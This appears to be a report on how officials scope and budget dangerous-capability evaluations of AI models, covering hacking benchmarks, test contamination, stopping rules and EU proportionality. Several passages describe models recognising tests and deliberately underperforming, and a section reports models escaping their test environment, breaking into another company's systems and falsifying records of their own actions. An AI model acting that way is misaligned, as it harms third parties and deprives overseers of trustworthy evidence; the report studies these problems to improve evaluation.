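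Evaluators can detect the problem by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and checking whether the score drops. To prevent it, they have to keep the questions away from developers. In July, NIST (2026) opened a platform for this, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations submit a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment and scores them all the same way. It treats the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret. It plans to publish each model's name and scores, with measures of uncertainty.

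NIST's AITE platform can't yet help much with a scoping evaluation. Participation is voluntary, so a developer who expects a bad result can stay away. According to NIST's road map, which envisions hundreds of tasks, AITE started with three tests and results from one model. These tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and none measures a skill such as lateral movement. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* that people shouldn't expect similar results on new data and tasks.

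An official can copy the arrangement on a small scale by commissioning 30 new tasks and storing them on the agency's own computers. If the model runs on the company's servers, testing it sends the tasks to the company, so the official should first get the company's written promise not to keep them or train on them.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A saturated test can make a new model appear no more dangerous than the last one. AISI had this problem in May 2026 with its hacking suite, whose longest task takes a skilled person 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded at the longest tasks almost every time, so AISI could be fairly confident about the lower limit of their abilities, but its estimates of the upper limit had very wide error margins. Two models that both score 98 percent on such a test may differ greatly on longer tasks, so the official needs a harder test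 before treating them as equals.

A model can also fail a test because of difficulties unrelated to the capability being tested. One of AISI's simulated networks, Cooling Tower, tests attacks on industrial control equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers. McFadyen and colleagues reported in June that a newer version of the model was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. An official who wrote in April that the model couldn't attack industrial equipment would have had to withdraw the statement within about two months.

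Evaluators can catch this by recording the step at which each run stopped. If most runs end at the same early step, they can start a few more runs just beyond it. In the water company scenario, a model that never gets past the office computer's login screen hasn't attempted lateral movement, so 60 such failures are no evidence of whether it can move laterally.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can detect this. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify each one. Because models respond differently to different wordings, they wrote 20 questions and chose, for each model, up to five that best brought out its ability to distinguish tests from real use.

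Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model in each closed family did best.

These scores probably overstate how often models notice a test unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly, though a model could also have answered dishonestly. The real transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble a company's actual traffic. The ratings also depended partly on which model wrote the transcript. For example, all the models tended to rate Claude's transcripts as more like real use, and the scores above don't correct for this.

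Models don't always behave differently when they recognise a test, and the evidence on how often they do is mixed. Researchers have shown that models can deliberately underperform on capability tests. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

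The most visible sign that a model has recognised a test is a remark about testing in its written reasoning. The absence of such a remark is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results. Their software is public, so an official's technical staff could run it on the scoping tasks.

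Evaluators can also make the tasks harder to recognise as tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, which studied open-weight models in scenarios that tempt them to misbehave, found that recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions that told the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated recognition even in capable models. For the water company, a believable request from a network administrator would probably work better than an odd assignment set in an elaborate fictional company.

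### Paths to harm that nobody tested

A model can fail a well-designed test of lateral movement and still help with an attack that doesn't require moving between computers. If the angry developer's own account can already edit the pumping schedule, the developer needs help making changes that operators won't notice, which the test doesn't measure. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may find paths to harm that human experts would miss. For instance, a language model that has also learned from genetic data might spot a biological threat that no evaluator has thought of.

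A low score doesn't reveal whether the evaluators missed a path to harm. Missed paths usually come to light when an incident follows one or a specialist thinks of one. An inexpensive way to look for them is to ask a specialist who hasn't seen the tests to plan the attack from scratch. If the plan contains a step that the evaluators didn't test, the low score doesn't cover that plan. This works better for human attackers than for a model acting on its own, because the specialist thinks as a person would.

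### Whether a low score can show that a capability is absent

Even after all these checks, evaluators can't be certain that they have found everything a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations establish only a lower bound on capability. Success at a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but failure is much less informative because nobody has a principled way to tell whether evaluators have drawn out the model's best performance. Further training, new tools or different prompting could let the model succeed. Even a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might learn the missing skills from instructions and examples in its prompt. In their view, more thorough testing can't remove this limit as long as evaluators judge capability by observed behaviour.

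METR's template is less strict because it allows a rule-out when a model still fails after a realistic attacker's effort. Stelling and colleagues found a similar principle in Microsoft's framework, which calls for evaluators to scale up their elicitation to match the resources of the relevant attackers. They gave Microsoft 75 percent on this criterion and wanted more detail on the resources it assumes attackers have.

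The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can in principle assess how people might misuse an existing model, if they are better than attackers at finding and exploiting its dangerous abilities. They think it extremely likely that current evaluations fall short of this. How far a low score can be trusted therefore depends on who the attacker is and what access they have.

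| Situation | Can a low score support a rule-out? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs using a model on the company's servers | Yes, if evaluators had fine-tuning and a version that doesn't refuse | Evaluators have better access and more skill than the attackers |
| State attackers | Doubtful | Their abilities are secret, and they may be able to steal the weights |
| Anyone using published weights | For weak attackers, and only for a limited time | Attackers have the same access as evaluators and can keep trying as methods improve |
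| A model acting on its own | No | It may use abilities that human evaluators failed to draw out |

Most scoping evaluations of hosted chatbots fall in the first row, so the rule-out position seems reasonable for them. But evaluators can still easily underestimate an attacker's effort if they spread their budget over many tasks. If they spend $600 on 60 test networks, each network gets $10, while an employee with $1,000 and only one network to attack can spend a hundred times as much on it. Evaluators should spend an attacker's whole budget on each of at least a few tasks.

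Bowen and colleagues respond to the lower-bound argument by saying that policymakers can treat scores as lower bounds and keep a safety margin, but that margin might have to be large. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. To allow for a sixfold rise, an official with a 10 percent threshold would need a score below about 1.7 percent at the smaller token limit, and showing that takes roughly 180 straight failures. At the larger limit, 29 are enough. It is therefore usually better to improve elicitation first and keep the margin for methods not yet invented.

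If evaluators can't match the likely attacker, the official should treat the capability as possibly present. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, releasing models with additional safeguards because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### What the written result should state

The official's memo has to make clear what a low score depends on. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. If an assumption lacks a justification, they think nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests and regulators should stop development, which goes much further than a scoping evaluation can.

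Trusting a low score from an existing model requires three assumptions: that the evaluators considered every relevant path to harm, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail the real one, and that the evaluators adequately drew out the model's abilities. Forecasting a future model requires seven more, including that warning signs will appear early enough for evaluators to catch them. An official can avoid most of this forecasting by limiting the result to one version and giving it an expiry date.

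A result should expire before its fixed date after changes such as new tools, better elicitation, higher token limits or publication of the weights. AISI points out that larger token budgets also become more accessible as token prices fall, so an attack that costs too much in March may be affordable by September. The fixed date is still necessary because an official may not hear about every such change.

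An entry for the water company might read as follows, with invented results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | No detailed assessment of lateral movement needed for the March version, where the attacker is a developer at the company who can't edit the pumping schedule |
| Result | No successes in 60 attempts, one on each of 60 networks; success rate at most 4.9 percent (95 percent confidence), against a threshold of 10 percent |
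| Elicitation effort | Version that doesn't refuse; two separately built tool setups; 50 million tokens per attempt; $1,000 spent on each of three further networks, also without success; a developer corrected simple errors; no fine-tuning |
| Assumption: evaluators considered the relevant paths | Two engineers planned attacks without seeing the tests. One plan needed no lateral movement because the attacker could already edit the schedule. Assumption not justified for staff with that access |
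| Assumption: a model that fails here would fail on a real network | An engineer from a water company reviewed the networks and found 52 of the 60 realistic. Moderate evidence |
| Assumption: elicitation was adequate | The average number of steps completed stopped rising at 20 million tokens in both setups. Good evidence for an employee, none for a state |
| Test recognition | The model's reasoning mentioned a test in 4 of 60 attempts |
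| Not covered | Outside attackers; the model acting on its own |
| Lapses | 1 September, or earlier if the company changes the model, its tools or its token limit, or publishes the weights, or if a similar attack occurs |

Although the model never succeeded at the task, the engineers' objection narrowed what the official could conclude. The official still has to find out whether the model can help developers with edit access to the schedule hide a harmful change from the operators.

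## How much further testing is justified

The engineers' objection leaves the official with an open question about staff who can edit the pumping schedule. Testing a few more prompts would take an afternoon. A study in which developers try to hide a harmful change from real operators, with and without the model, could take months and would need the company's cooperation. The official has to decide how much more testing the remaining doubt justifies, and explain the decision to a company that may think the testing is excessive.

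### Suitable, necessary and balanced

Under EU law's principle of proportionality, a public authority's measure must be suitable for its aim and necessary to achieve it, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. Mougan and colleagues apply this principle to AI evaluations, drawing on workshops that the EU's AI Office convened.

An evaluation is suitable if it provides at least a minimum of information about the risk. They propose four criteria for judging this:

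- A realistic test includes the obstacles an attacker would meet, such as incomplete information and unusual system settings.
- A sensitive test registers meaningful changes in performance, so it is neither saturated nor so hard that every model scores near zero.
- A specific test measures something that matters in the risk scenario, such as one step of an attack.
- A rigorous test follows measurement science, so that its results are valid and repeatable.

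A test can meet each criterion to varying degrees, and Mougan and colleagues leave the threshold for passing to case-by-case judgement. A test that every current model fails isn't sensitive, but it can still support a rule-out.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation provides at least as much information at a lower burden. Burden includes the money, computing and staff time needed to build and run a test. It also includes intrusion, such as needing access to sensitive parts of a model or having to interrupt a service. For the pumping schedule, a study with 40 developers would be unnecessary if five engineers could settle the question as well by reviewing the model's suggestions.

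Balancing means weighing the information an evaluation would provide against the burden it would impose. How much testing is justified depends on how risky the model seems and how certain that judgment is. It also depends on the company, since a start-up can reasonably object to a burden that a large developer would hardly notice. A developer can't cite a constraint it created, such as an announced Friday release, as a reason to skip a two-week test.

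Mougan and colleagues plot evaluations on a chart of burden against effectiveness. Each method is a curve, because evaluators can run it with more tasks or better tools, which increases both burden and effectiveness. A minimum level of effectiveness excludes evaluations that are too weak to be suitable. Of the rest, only those on the outer edge, called the Pareto frontier, are necessary, because every other evaluation has an alternative that is as effective and less burdensome. Balancing means choosing a point along that frontier.

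In an invented example, test A costs $500 and catches 60 percent of dangerous models, test B costs $2,000 and also catches 60 percent, and test C costs $3,000 and catches 80 percent. Test A makes test B unnecessary. The choice between A and C depends on whether catching another 20 percent of dangerous models is worth an extra $2,500.

In practice, nobody can draw this chart accurately. One test may reveal more about an AI system's ability to find software flaws and another more about its ability to exploit them, and there is no common unit for comparing the two. Mougan and colleagues treat the measurement as an open research problem and accept that the final choice is partly a value judgement. EU courts leave regulators some discretion when an assessment is technically complex, so it is worth recording which alternatives the official compared and why they chose one over the others.

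### Three tests of hacking skill

The article's worked example concerns someone who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The article compares three benchmarks, and one of its authors, Vasilios Mavroudis, helped create the first.

*HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) tests models on a copy of the Nginx web server that contains 14 planted flaws. Evaluators give the model the flawed files and the name of the error to trigger. The model writes an input meant to trigger it, sees the result, and tries again, up to 15 times. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 13 of the 14 tasks, and o1-mini, released the same month, solved one.

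Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, set up 25 real software systems with 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. The model has to find, exploit and patch each flaw, which makes 120 tasks. To score the search task, evaluators run the model's attack on the flawed system and on repaired copies. The attack counts if it works on the flawed system and fails on at least one repaired copy. This identifies which flaw the model found. Zhang and colleagues also varied how much help the model got: none, the category of weakness, the title of the original report, or the whole report.

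*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) collects 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. In the main task, the model gets the code and a short description of a flaw, and has to write an input that crashes the program by triggering that flaw. Evaluators run the input on the versions from before and after the repair, and count a success only if it crashes the unrepaired version but not the repaired one.

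| | HonestCyberEval | BountyBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 14 | 120 | 1,507, or a random subset of 300 |
| Cost of a full run | About $1 to $327, depending on the model | $78 to $862 | About $3,000 without extended reasoning |
| Best scores at publication | 93% | Finding 12.5%, exploiting 67.5%, patching 90% | 17.9% on all tasks; 22% on the subset, with extended reasoning |
| Success rate that a complete failure can't exclude (95 percent confidence) | Up to 19% | Up to 7%, on the 40 search tasks | Up to 0.2% on all tasks; 1% on the subset |

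The last row applies the earlier calculation for repeated failures to show how much we can learn from the large benchmark. A model that fails every task in HonestCyberEval could still have a success rate of 19 percent on tasks of that kind.

Mougan and colleagues rank HonestCyberEval as the least burdensome method and CyberGym as apparently the most expensive. The published costs support this ranking for full runs, but the costs per task are similar. CyberGym cost about $2 per task, BountyBench between $0.65 and about $7, and HonestCyberEval up to $23. CyberGym is expensive mainly because it has many tasks, and an official can run 50 of them for about $100. HonestCyberEval still has the advantage of being one self-contained program, while BountyBench requires staff to get 25 systems working.

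Newer models and higher limits change these figures. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a different test of finding and patching flaws, the four leading models in November cost between $1.34 and $5.11 per task. At those prices, running all of CyberGym would cost about $2,000 to $7,700. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, at roughly $10 a run, it would cost about $15,000. These sums are very small for a large AI developer, so its main burdens are delay, staff time and access.

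Scores have also risen. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website that collects published CyberGym results, lists 51 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 83.1 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported the latter in April 2026, for all 1,507 tasks with one attempt each. The site warns against comparing that score with results on the 300-task subset, but the gap from 22 percent is too large for the choice of tasks to explain.

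A high score on CyberGym would not show that a model poses the threat in the case study. In the main task, evaluators give the model a description of the flaw, and the model only has to crash the program, which is much easier than taking control of it. Mougan and colleagues nonetheless describe the benchmark as a highly realistic end-to-end evaluation of discovery and exploitation. Wang and colleagues list exploitation as future work. Their hardest setting omits the description and so comes closer to testing discovery. GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5 percent of the flaws in that setting.

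### Moving to the next test

Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require HonestCyberEval first, and BountyBench or CyberGym only if signs of higher risk emerge. Testing stops if the system convincingly fails the simple test, and moves to a more demanding one if the result is inconclusive, saturated or worrying.

If a small model solves none of the 14 tasks, and the official has checked that refusals didn't cause the failures, they could reasonably stop, because the tasks are far easier than finding an unknown flaw. The check matters because o1-preview at first refused some tasks that it later solved. An official who worries about the 19 percent bound could run 29 CyberGym tasks in the easiest setting, which also gives the model the repair. This would cost about $60, and if the model failed all 29, the bound would fall to 10 percent.

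Now suppose the model solves ten tasks, as o3-mini did. This shows little about real attacks, so the official moves on to BountyBench, where the levels of help show what the model lacks. The model may exploit most flaws when it has the full report but find none without one. It would then lack the critical skill for attackers who need unknown flaws. But it could still help them attack a water company that installs repairs two years late, because they can read about its flaws in public reports. This result would therefore justify further testing only for attacks on known flaws.

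The official should skip the first step for the strongest current models and start them on the hardest suitable test. A model from 2024 solved 13 of the 14 planted flaws, so a pass by a leading model from late 2026 is predictable and would provide no information.

Even that test may be saturated, and then evaluators have to renew it. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on the original and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5 percent. Because the models might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39 percent on it and Sol 5.5 percent. The scores may have fallen because the models had seen the older flaws, because the new ones are harder, or both. Either way, Astra scored about seven times as high as Sol on the new version, while their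 original scores were fairly close. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) renews CyberGym in another way, by testing every stage from discovering a flaw to repairing it.

### When to stop

Mougan and colleagues argue that testing should continue until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk, but they don't say how much confidence is enough. A workable rule is to stop when no plausible result of the next test would change the decision.

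Suppose the official has decided that a success rate of 10 percent on CyberGym's main task calls for a detailed assessment, and runs the 300-task subset for about $600. If the model solves 66 tasks, or 22 percent, the margin of error is about 5 points either way. Running the other 1,207 tasks couldn't plausibly change the decision, so the official should stop. If the model solves 36 tasks, or 12 percent, the margin is 3.7 points and the true rate could be above or below 10 percent. Running the remaining tasks would cost about $2,400 and narrow the margin to about 1.6 points. That money is worth spending when the alternative is a detailed assessment that takes 20 staff-weeks and may not be needed.

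*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, similarly recommends that evaluators running uplift studies enlarge the sample if the confidence interval overlaps the threshold.

Under the rule, the official also stops capability testing when the evidence of danger is already strong. If a model is far past the threshold, another capability test will mostly refine the estimate of how dangerous it is. The official can act on the danger at once and spend the remaining budget on testing whether the safeguards work.

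A larger sample reduces only the error that comes from chance. If the official doubts whether crashing a program has much to do with attacking a water company, 1,207 more crashes won't resolve that doubt. An hour with an engineer, or five tasks on a realistic network, would be more useful.

### Lighter-touch evaluations in the EU Code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models, sets out a similar progression for companies. Under Measure 1.2, signatories run lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points that each company sets. A trigger point can be a date, a stage of development, an amount of training compute, a wider group of users, more computing power for running the model, or a new tool. A company might run automated hacking tests every three months, each time training compute doubles, and before giving the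 model a web browser.

These evaluations don't have to meet the detailed standards in the chapter's Appendix 3, which apply to full evaluations. But each company's safety framework must describe and justify its trigger points. The results can lead signatories to start a full assessment, in which they identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add protections and repeat the assessment.

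In the chapter's opening principles, signatories recognise that they will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. A screening test can therefore be enough, but the standard is demanding. Fourteen failed attempts would probably not meet it, because a success rate of 19 percent would still be possible.

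Another principle is that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk, which favours less testing of weaker models. The precautionary principle favours more testing where scientific data are poor. Mougan and colleagues try to reconcile the two by giving considerable weight, in the balancing step, to testing until the risk estimate is adequately reliable. On that reading, a company can object that a cheaper test would be equally informative, but an objection based only on cost is weak while the danger remains unclear.

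The duties behind the chapter have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026. An AI Office official who demands a costly evaluation may now have to defend it under the proportionality principle. Mougan and colleagues apply that principle to the burden on the company, but the regulator's staff are scarce too. When the experts who chaired the drafting published the final text, they urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

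### Types of assessment in company practice

The Frontier Model Forum describes a progression that applies to more than hacking. Its three common types of assessment differ in what a developer can conclude from a reassuring result.

| Type | What evaluators do | What a reassuring result establishes | What calls for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compare the model's benchmark scores with those of a model already assessed | The risk is acceptable, because the model is weaker than one that was safe without safeguards, or similar to one whose safeguards it will share | Gains over the earlier model, especially close to a threshold |
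| Bottleneck | Test a skill that experts think attackers lack | An important obstacle would remain even if everyone had the model | The model overcomes every obstacle the experts can identify |
| Threat simulation | Have people carry out a large part of a simulated attack, with and without the model | The model doesn't appear to enable the attack, whichever skills the attack depends on | Clear help from the model, which leads to work on safeguards |

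The three cyber benchmarks are mostly bottleneck tests, though a developer can also use their scores to compare models. One of AISI's simulated networks comes closer to a threat simulation, since the model has to complete a whole attack.

Some developers start with a subset of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first scores come close to a level of concern. If the model is far from any threshold, a modest gain over its predecessor may not require more testing, because even a large measurement error wouldn't put the model near a threshold. Many developers also set fixed triggers, like those in Anthropic's 2025 policy, that lead to fuller testing however far away the threshold seems.

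Benchmark comparisons can miss a new kind of ability. A model that has learned to interpret video of laboratory work might score below its rivals on general tests and still deserve a thorough biological assessment. The Forum recommends asking subject experts whether a new ability changes what an attacker could do. Basic computer use might not change it if attackers can already do the same things in other ways.

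Bottleneck tests depend on experts choosing the right obstacle. Experts may agree that a novice's main difficulty is thinking of a new biological threat, but a model that is bad at this may still help with other steps. Evaluators also usually test one model at a time, while an attacker can use one model for ideas and another for the practical details. A threat simulation doesn't depend on choosing an obstacle, which is one reason to pay for it when experts disagree. Developers sometimes run a simulation early to check that their cheaper tests measure the right thing.

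Raman and colleagues relay a simpler, two-step proposal. Evaluators run public benchmarks first, because these are quick and cheap, and bring in expert red teams only if a score indicates high potential for misuse. Red teams cost more but are more accurate, because the experts can use details too sensitive for a public test.

The proposal works only if the first threshold is sensible. For models whose weights the developer will publish, Raman and colleagues suggest a margin of safety, such as a threshold halfway to the level of human experts. Experts scored 43.3 percent on the chemistry questions of WMDP, one of the benchmarks they mention. Half of that is about 22 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-option questions. Halfway between guessing and the experts is about 34 percent. The coding model CWM scored 64.6 percent, and stronger models generally score higher,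 so either threshold would send almost every recent model to the red team. The first step needs a harder benchmark if it is to save any work.

### Dividing effort between today's models and severe dangers

An agency that tests models year after year also has to divide its budget between dangers that current models are close to posing and severe ones that may arise later. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this choice.

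One model places dangers on a single scale of severity and assumes that each part of the scale has a detection rate, which is higher where evaluators have better tests. Evaluators estimate a system's danger by the most severe capability they have detected. If the detection rate is constant at k and a system has gone a distance d past a threshold, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is e^(−kd).

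In one of their illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. With k at 0.5, a system that reaches 10 has about an 8 percent chance of crossing the threshold undetected (e^(−2.5)). If the evaluators stop building good tests above level 6 and k falls to 0.1 there, the chance rises to about 41 percent. If k is instead 2 up to level 6 and 0.1 above it, the chance is about 9 percent. Good tests just past the threshold therefore make up for much of the weakness of tests at higher levels.

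Bova and colleagues then simulated agencies that build up their tests over time. An agency that tested only for dangers near the current frontier underestimated AI systems by a growing amount, because each estimate depended on earlier ones that were too low. An agency that tested only whether systems had crossed a distant threshold couldn't see the trend towards it and had less time to prepare. The researchers conclude that a fixed budget should cover both kinds of test.

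Their formula also shows why splitting the budget helps. Suppose an agency can afford tests with a combined strength of 4, so that a system that should trigger all of them escapes with probability e^(−4), or about 2 percent. If the agency spends everything on tests near the frontier, it will almost certainly notice a small step forward but cannot notice a jump past the severe threshold. If it spends everything on tests for severe dangers, the reverse is true. If it spends half on each, it can notice both kinds of change, with about a 14 percent chance (e^(−2)) of missing each one.

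The model doesn't determine the best split, and its numbers are only illustrative. It assumes that dangers can be ranked in a single order of severity and that tests never raise false alarms, and Bova and colleagues concede that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The general advice is still plausible, because the first tests of a neglected danger reveal more than the last few tests of a familiar one.

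In hacking, the renewed ExploitBench is a test near the frontier because it shows how far apart the newest models are. Attacks on hardened systems, which have special protection, test for severe capability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI reported that, in expert-led assessments without production safeguards, the same model used previously unknown flaws to run its own code in hardened browsers. The teams may have meant different things by "hardened", or one may have drawn out more of the model's ability. An official who had commissioned only one of these tests could have reached the wrong conclusion, so the budget for severe dangers should cover a second team when the first finds nothing.

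### When an assessment outgrows its plan

Testing can also take far more work than anyone planned, especially once evaluators start reading what a model did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July and August 2026. Models that OpenAI was testing internally had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR and the research organisation Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate.

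The investigators planned two days on site and stayed for six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to review, too many for people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. This cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits, enough to run all of CyberGym about 130 times at its 2025 price. The agents were often unreliable. About 10 percent of the models' activity was missing from the transcripts, and in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, the models had used techniques for falsifying the record of their own actions.

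This was an investigation of a serious incident, so it isn't a good guide to how long an ordinary detailed assessment will take. The extra days were probably proportionate, since the models had already harmed another company. But an official can also need more time than planned on a smaller assessment. If a test of the pumping schedule produces 60 long transcripts and the first five contain something odd, someone has to read the other 55, and the plan probably didn't allow time for that.

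Approving the work in stages can limit this. The official could pay for two days first, then ask the evaluators which question is still open, what answer would change the decision, and how much it would cost to get that answer. Settling access beforehand also helps, because extra time doesn't make up for missing access. The investigators at OpenAI couldn't question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and a seventh day on the same terms wouldn't have changed that.

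## Setting the scope when the use is not yet known

The tests for the water company were possible because the official knew who the attacker was, what access that person had and which tools came with the system. Often none of this is known. A company may release a general-purpose model months before anyone builds a product on it, and an agency may want to use a model for a job that the model's evaluators never considered.

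| Situation | What the official can fix in advance | What has to stay open |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model before release | The version, the strongest configuration to test, the capability thresholds | Which products will use the model, who will use them and how far they will trust the answers |
| System that an agency wants for a known task | The users, the tools, the test cases, the failures that would rule the system out | The vendor's later changes, how staff will work with the system, whether the service improves |
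| Tested model moved to a new use | Which earlier results still hold | Whatever depended on the old users, tools or safeguards |

### A general-purpose model before release

Suppose three kinds of user matter: a novice, a trained professional and an organised criminal group. They can reach the model through the company's service, with its safeguards, or download the weights. Either way, they can use the model alone or with a full set of tools, such as a web browser and a program for running code. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 configurations.

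| User | Service, no tools | Service, full tools | Open weights, no tools | Open weights, full tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Test |
| Professional | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Test |
| Criminal group | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Test |

For a risk that depends on capability, such as help with a cyberattack, three tests can cover the whole grid, one for each kind of user with access to the weights and all the tools. Such a user can remove the safeguards and ignore the tools, so if the model fails at the task here, it should also fail in the other three configurations. With 60 attempts per test at about $10 each, three tests cost about $1,800, while twelve would cost about $7,200.

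Testing only the criminal group would cost even less. That works if the group fails, but a skilled group often succeeds without any help, and then the test can't measure how much the model helps a novice. The official also has to define each kind of user, and could borrow a definition from the European Commission's Code. For the purpose of protecting model weights from theft, the Code describes a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

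The shortcut assumes that the tested configuration is the strongest. A company's service may give the model more computing time per answer, or a better search tool, than a criminal group could arrange. Tools also don't help every model equally. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same supporting software raised one model's score on one measure to the maximum and left another model's score unchanged. Evaluators should therefore combine the best features of the service and the downloadable version, and try a second set of tools if the first makes no difference.

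Evaluators can test a version of the model without safeguards in place of the weights if the company doesn't plan to publish them. According to NIST (2026), developers frequently give such versions to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for testing national security risks.

If the model succeeds in one of the three tests, the official has to examine the weaker configurations individually. If it helps only the professional, three configurations remain in that row, for a total of six tests. The results might support offering the model as a service while withholding the weights. The Code's signatories have to report a similar comparison, between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk with the model's abilities fully drawn out.

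### Harm from ordinary use

The Code also describes risks that grow with a model's reach, and three tests of the strongest configuration reveal little about these. Suppose the downloaded version, with full tools, looks up drug doses and gets 1 percent of them wrong, while the free service answers from memory and gets 4 percent wrong. If 50,000 people use the downloaded version, 10 million use the free service, and each asks one such question a month, the downloaded version gives 500 wrong answers a month and the free service gives 400,000. An official who tested only the downloaded version would report an error rate of 1 percent and miss the higher rate in the free service.

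Over-reliance can follow the same pattern. Abrol, Chia and colleagues, in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, cite research showing that pupils who rely too much on AI can learn less. A basic tutor that only gives answers could do more harm than one with tools for setting exercises and tracking progress. Safeguards can also cause harm, such as when a filter blocks a worried parent's question about an overdose.

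Bias is easy to miss because evaluators usually report averages. If 95 percent of users get wrong answers 1.5 percent of the time, and the other 5 percent, who write in another language, get them 11.5 percent of the time, the overall rate is only 2 percent. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) makes a related criticism, that most safety tests don't account for who is asking. Advice on cutting calories may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

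For these harms, the official needs to test configurations that many people will use, even weak ones. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) recommends covering the full range of deployments that developers and their customers intend, not only the worst case. Nobody knows that range exactly before release, but the Code's signatories have to explain their assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into systems, and an official can ask any developer to do the same. A reasonable plan is to test the two most common uses the developer expects, list the others as untested, and compare the list with actual use three months after release.

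### A system for a known task

An agency that buys a system for one task can test the whole system, including its tools, filters and data. Suppose a labour agency wants an assistant that drafts replies to questions about unemployment benefits for caseworkers to check before sending. A high score on a public benchmark would show that the underlying model is generally capable, but not whether the assistant finds the right rule in the agency's database.

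*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, recommends test tasks that represent the system's purpose, advice that suits a small agency. For a medical documentation system, that means summarising conversations between clinicians and patients instead of answering multiple-choice questions. The labour agency could use past letters with the names removed. The format matters because, according to *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test.

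To ensure coverage, Singapore AISI recommends listing all categories and variations, then choosing cases from each. With six topics, three levels of difficulty and two languages, the labour agency has 36 categories. The guide also suggests starting with a small sample. Two letters per category would give 72 letters, which a few caseworkers could check in a day or two.

A sample of 72 letters has about a 98 percent chance of revealing a fault that affects 5 percent of all letters (1 − 0.95⁷²). It is much less likely to reveal a fault confined to one category. If the assistant gets 10 percent of the hard Spanish letters about seasonal work wrong, a sample of two such letters has only a 19 percent chance of revealing the fault, and a sample of ten has a 65 percent chance. The agency should therefore use the small sample to find common problems early, and test more letters in the categories where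 an error would harm a claimant most.

Evaluators should use the system as staff would, with the same filters, stored conversations and connected services, but in an isolated test environment so that no test letter reaches a claimant.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) favours evaluating the system as a whole, but acknowledges that tools can make the results harder to interpret. A letter might be correct more because of the database search than because of the model. A buyer can mostly ignore this problem until the system fails. When it does, Singapore AISI recommends testing the components separately to find out, for example, whether private data leaks while the system is using a tool or when it writes its answer.

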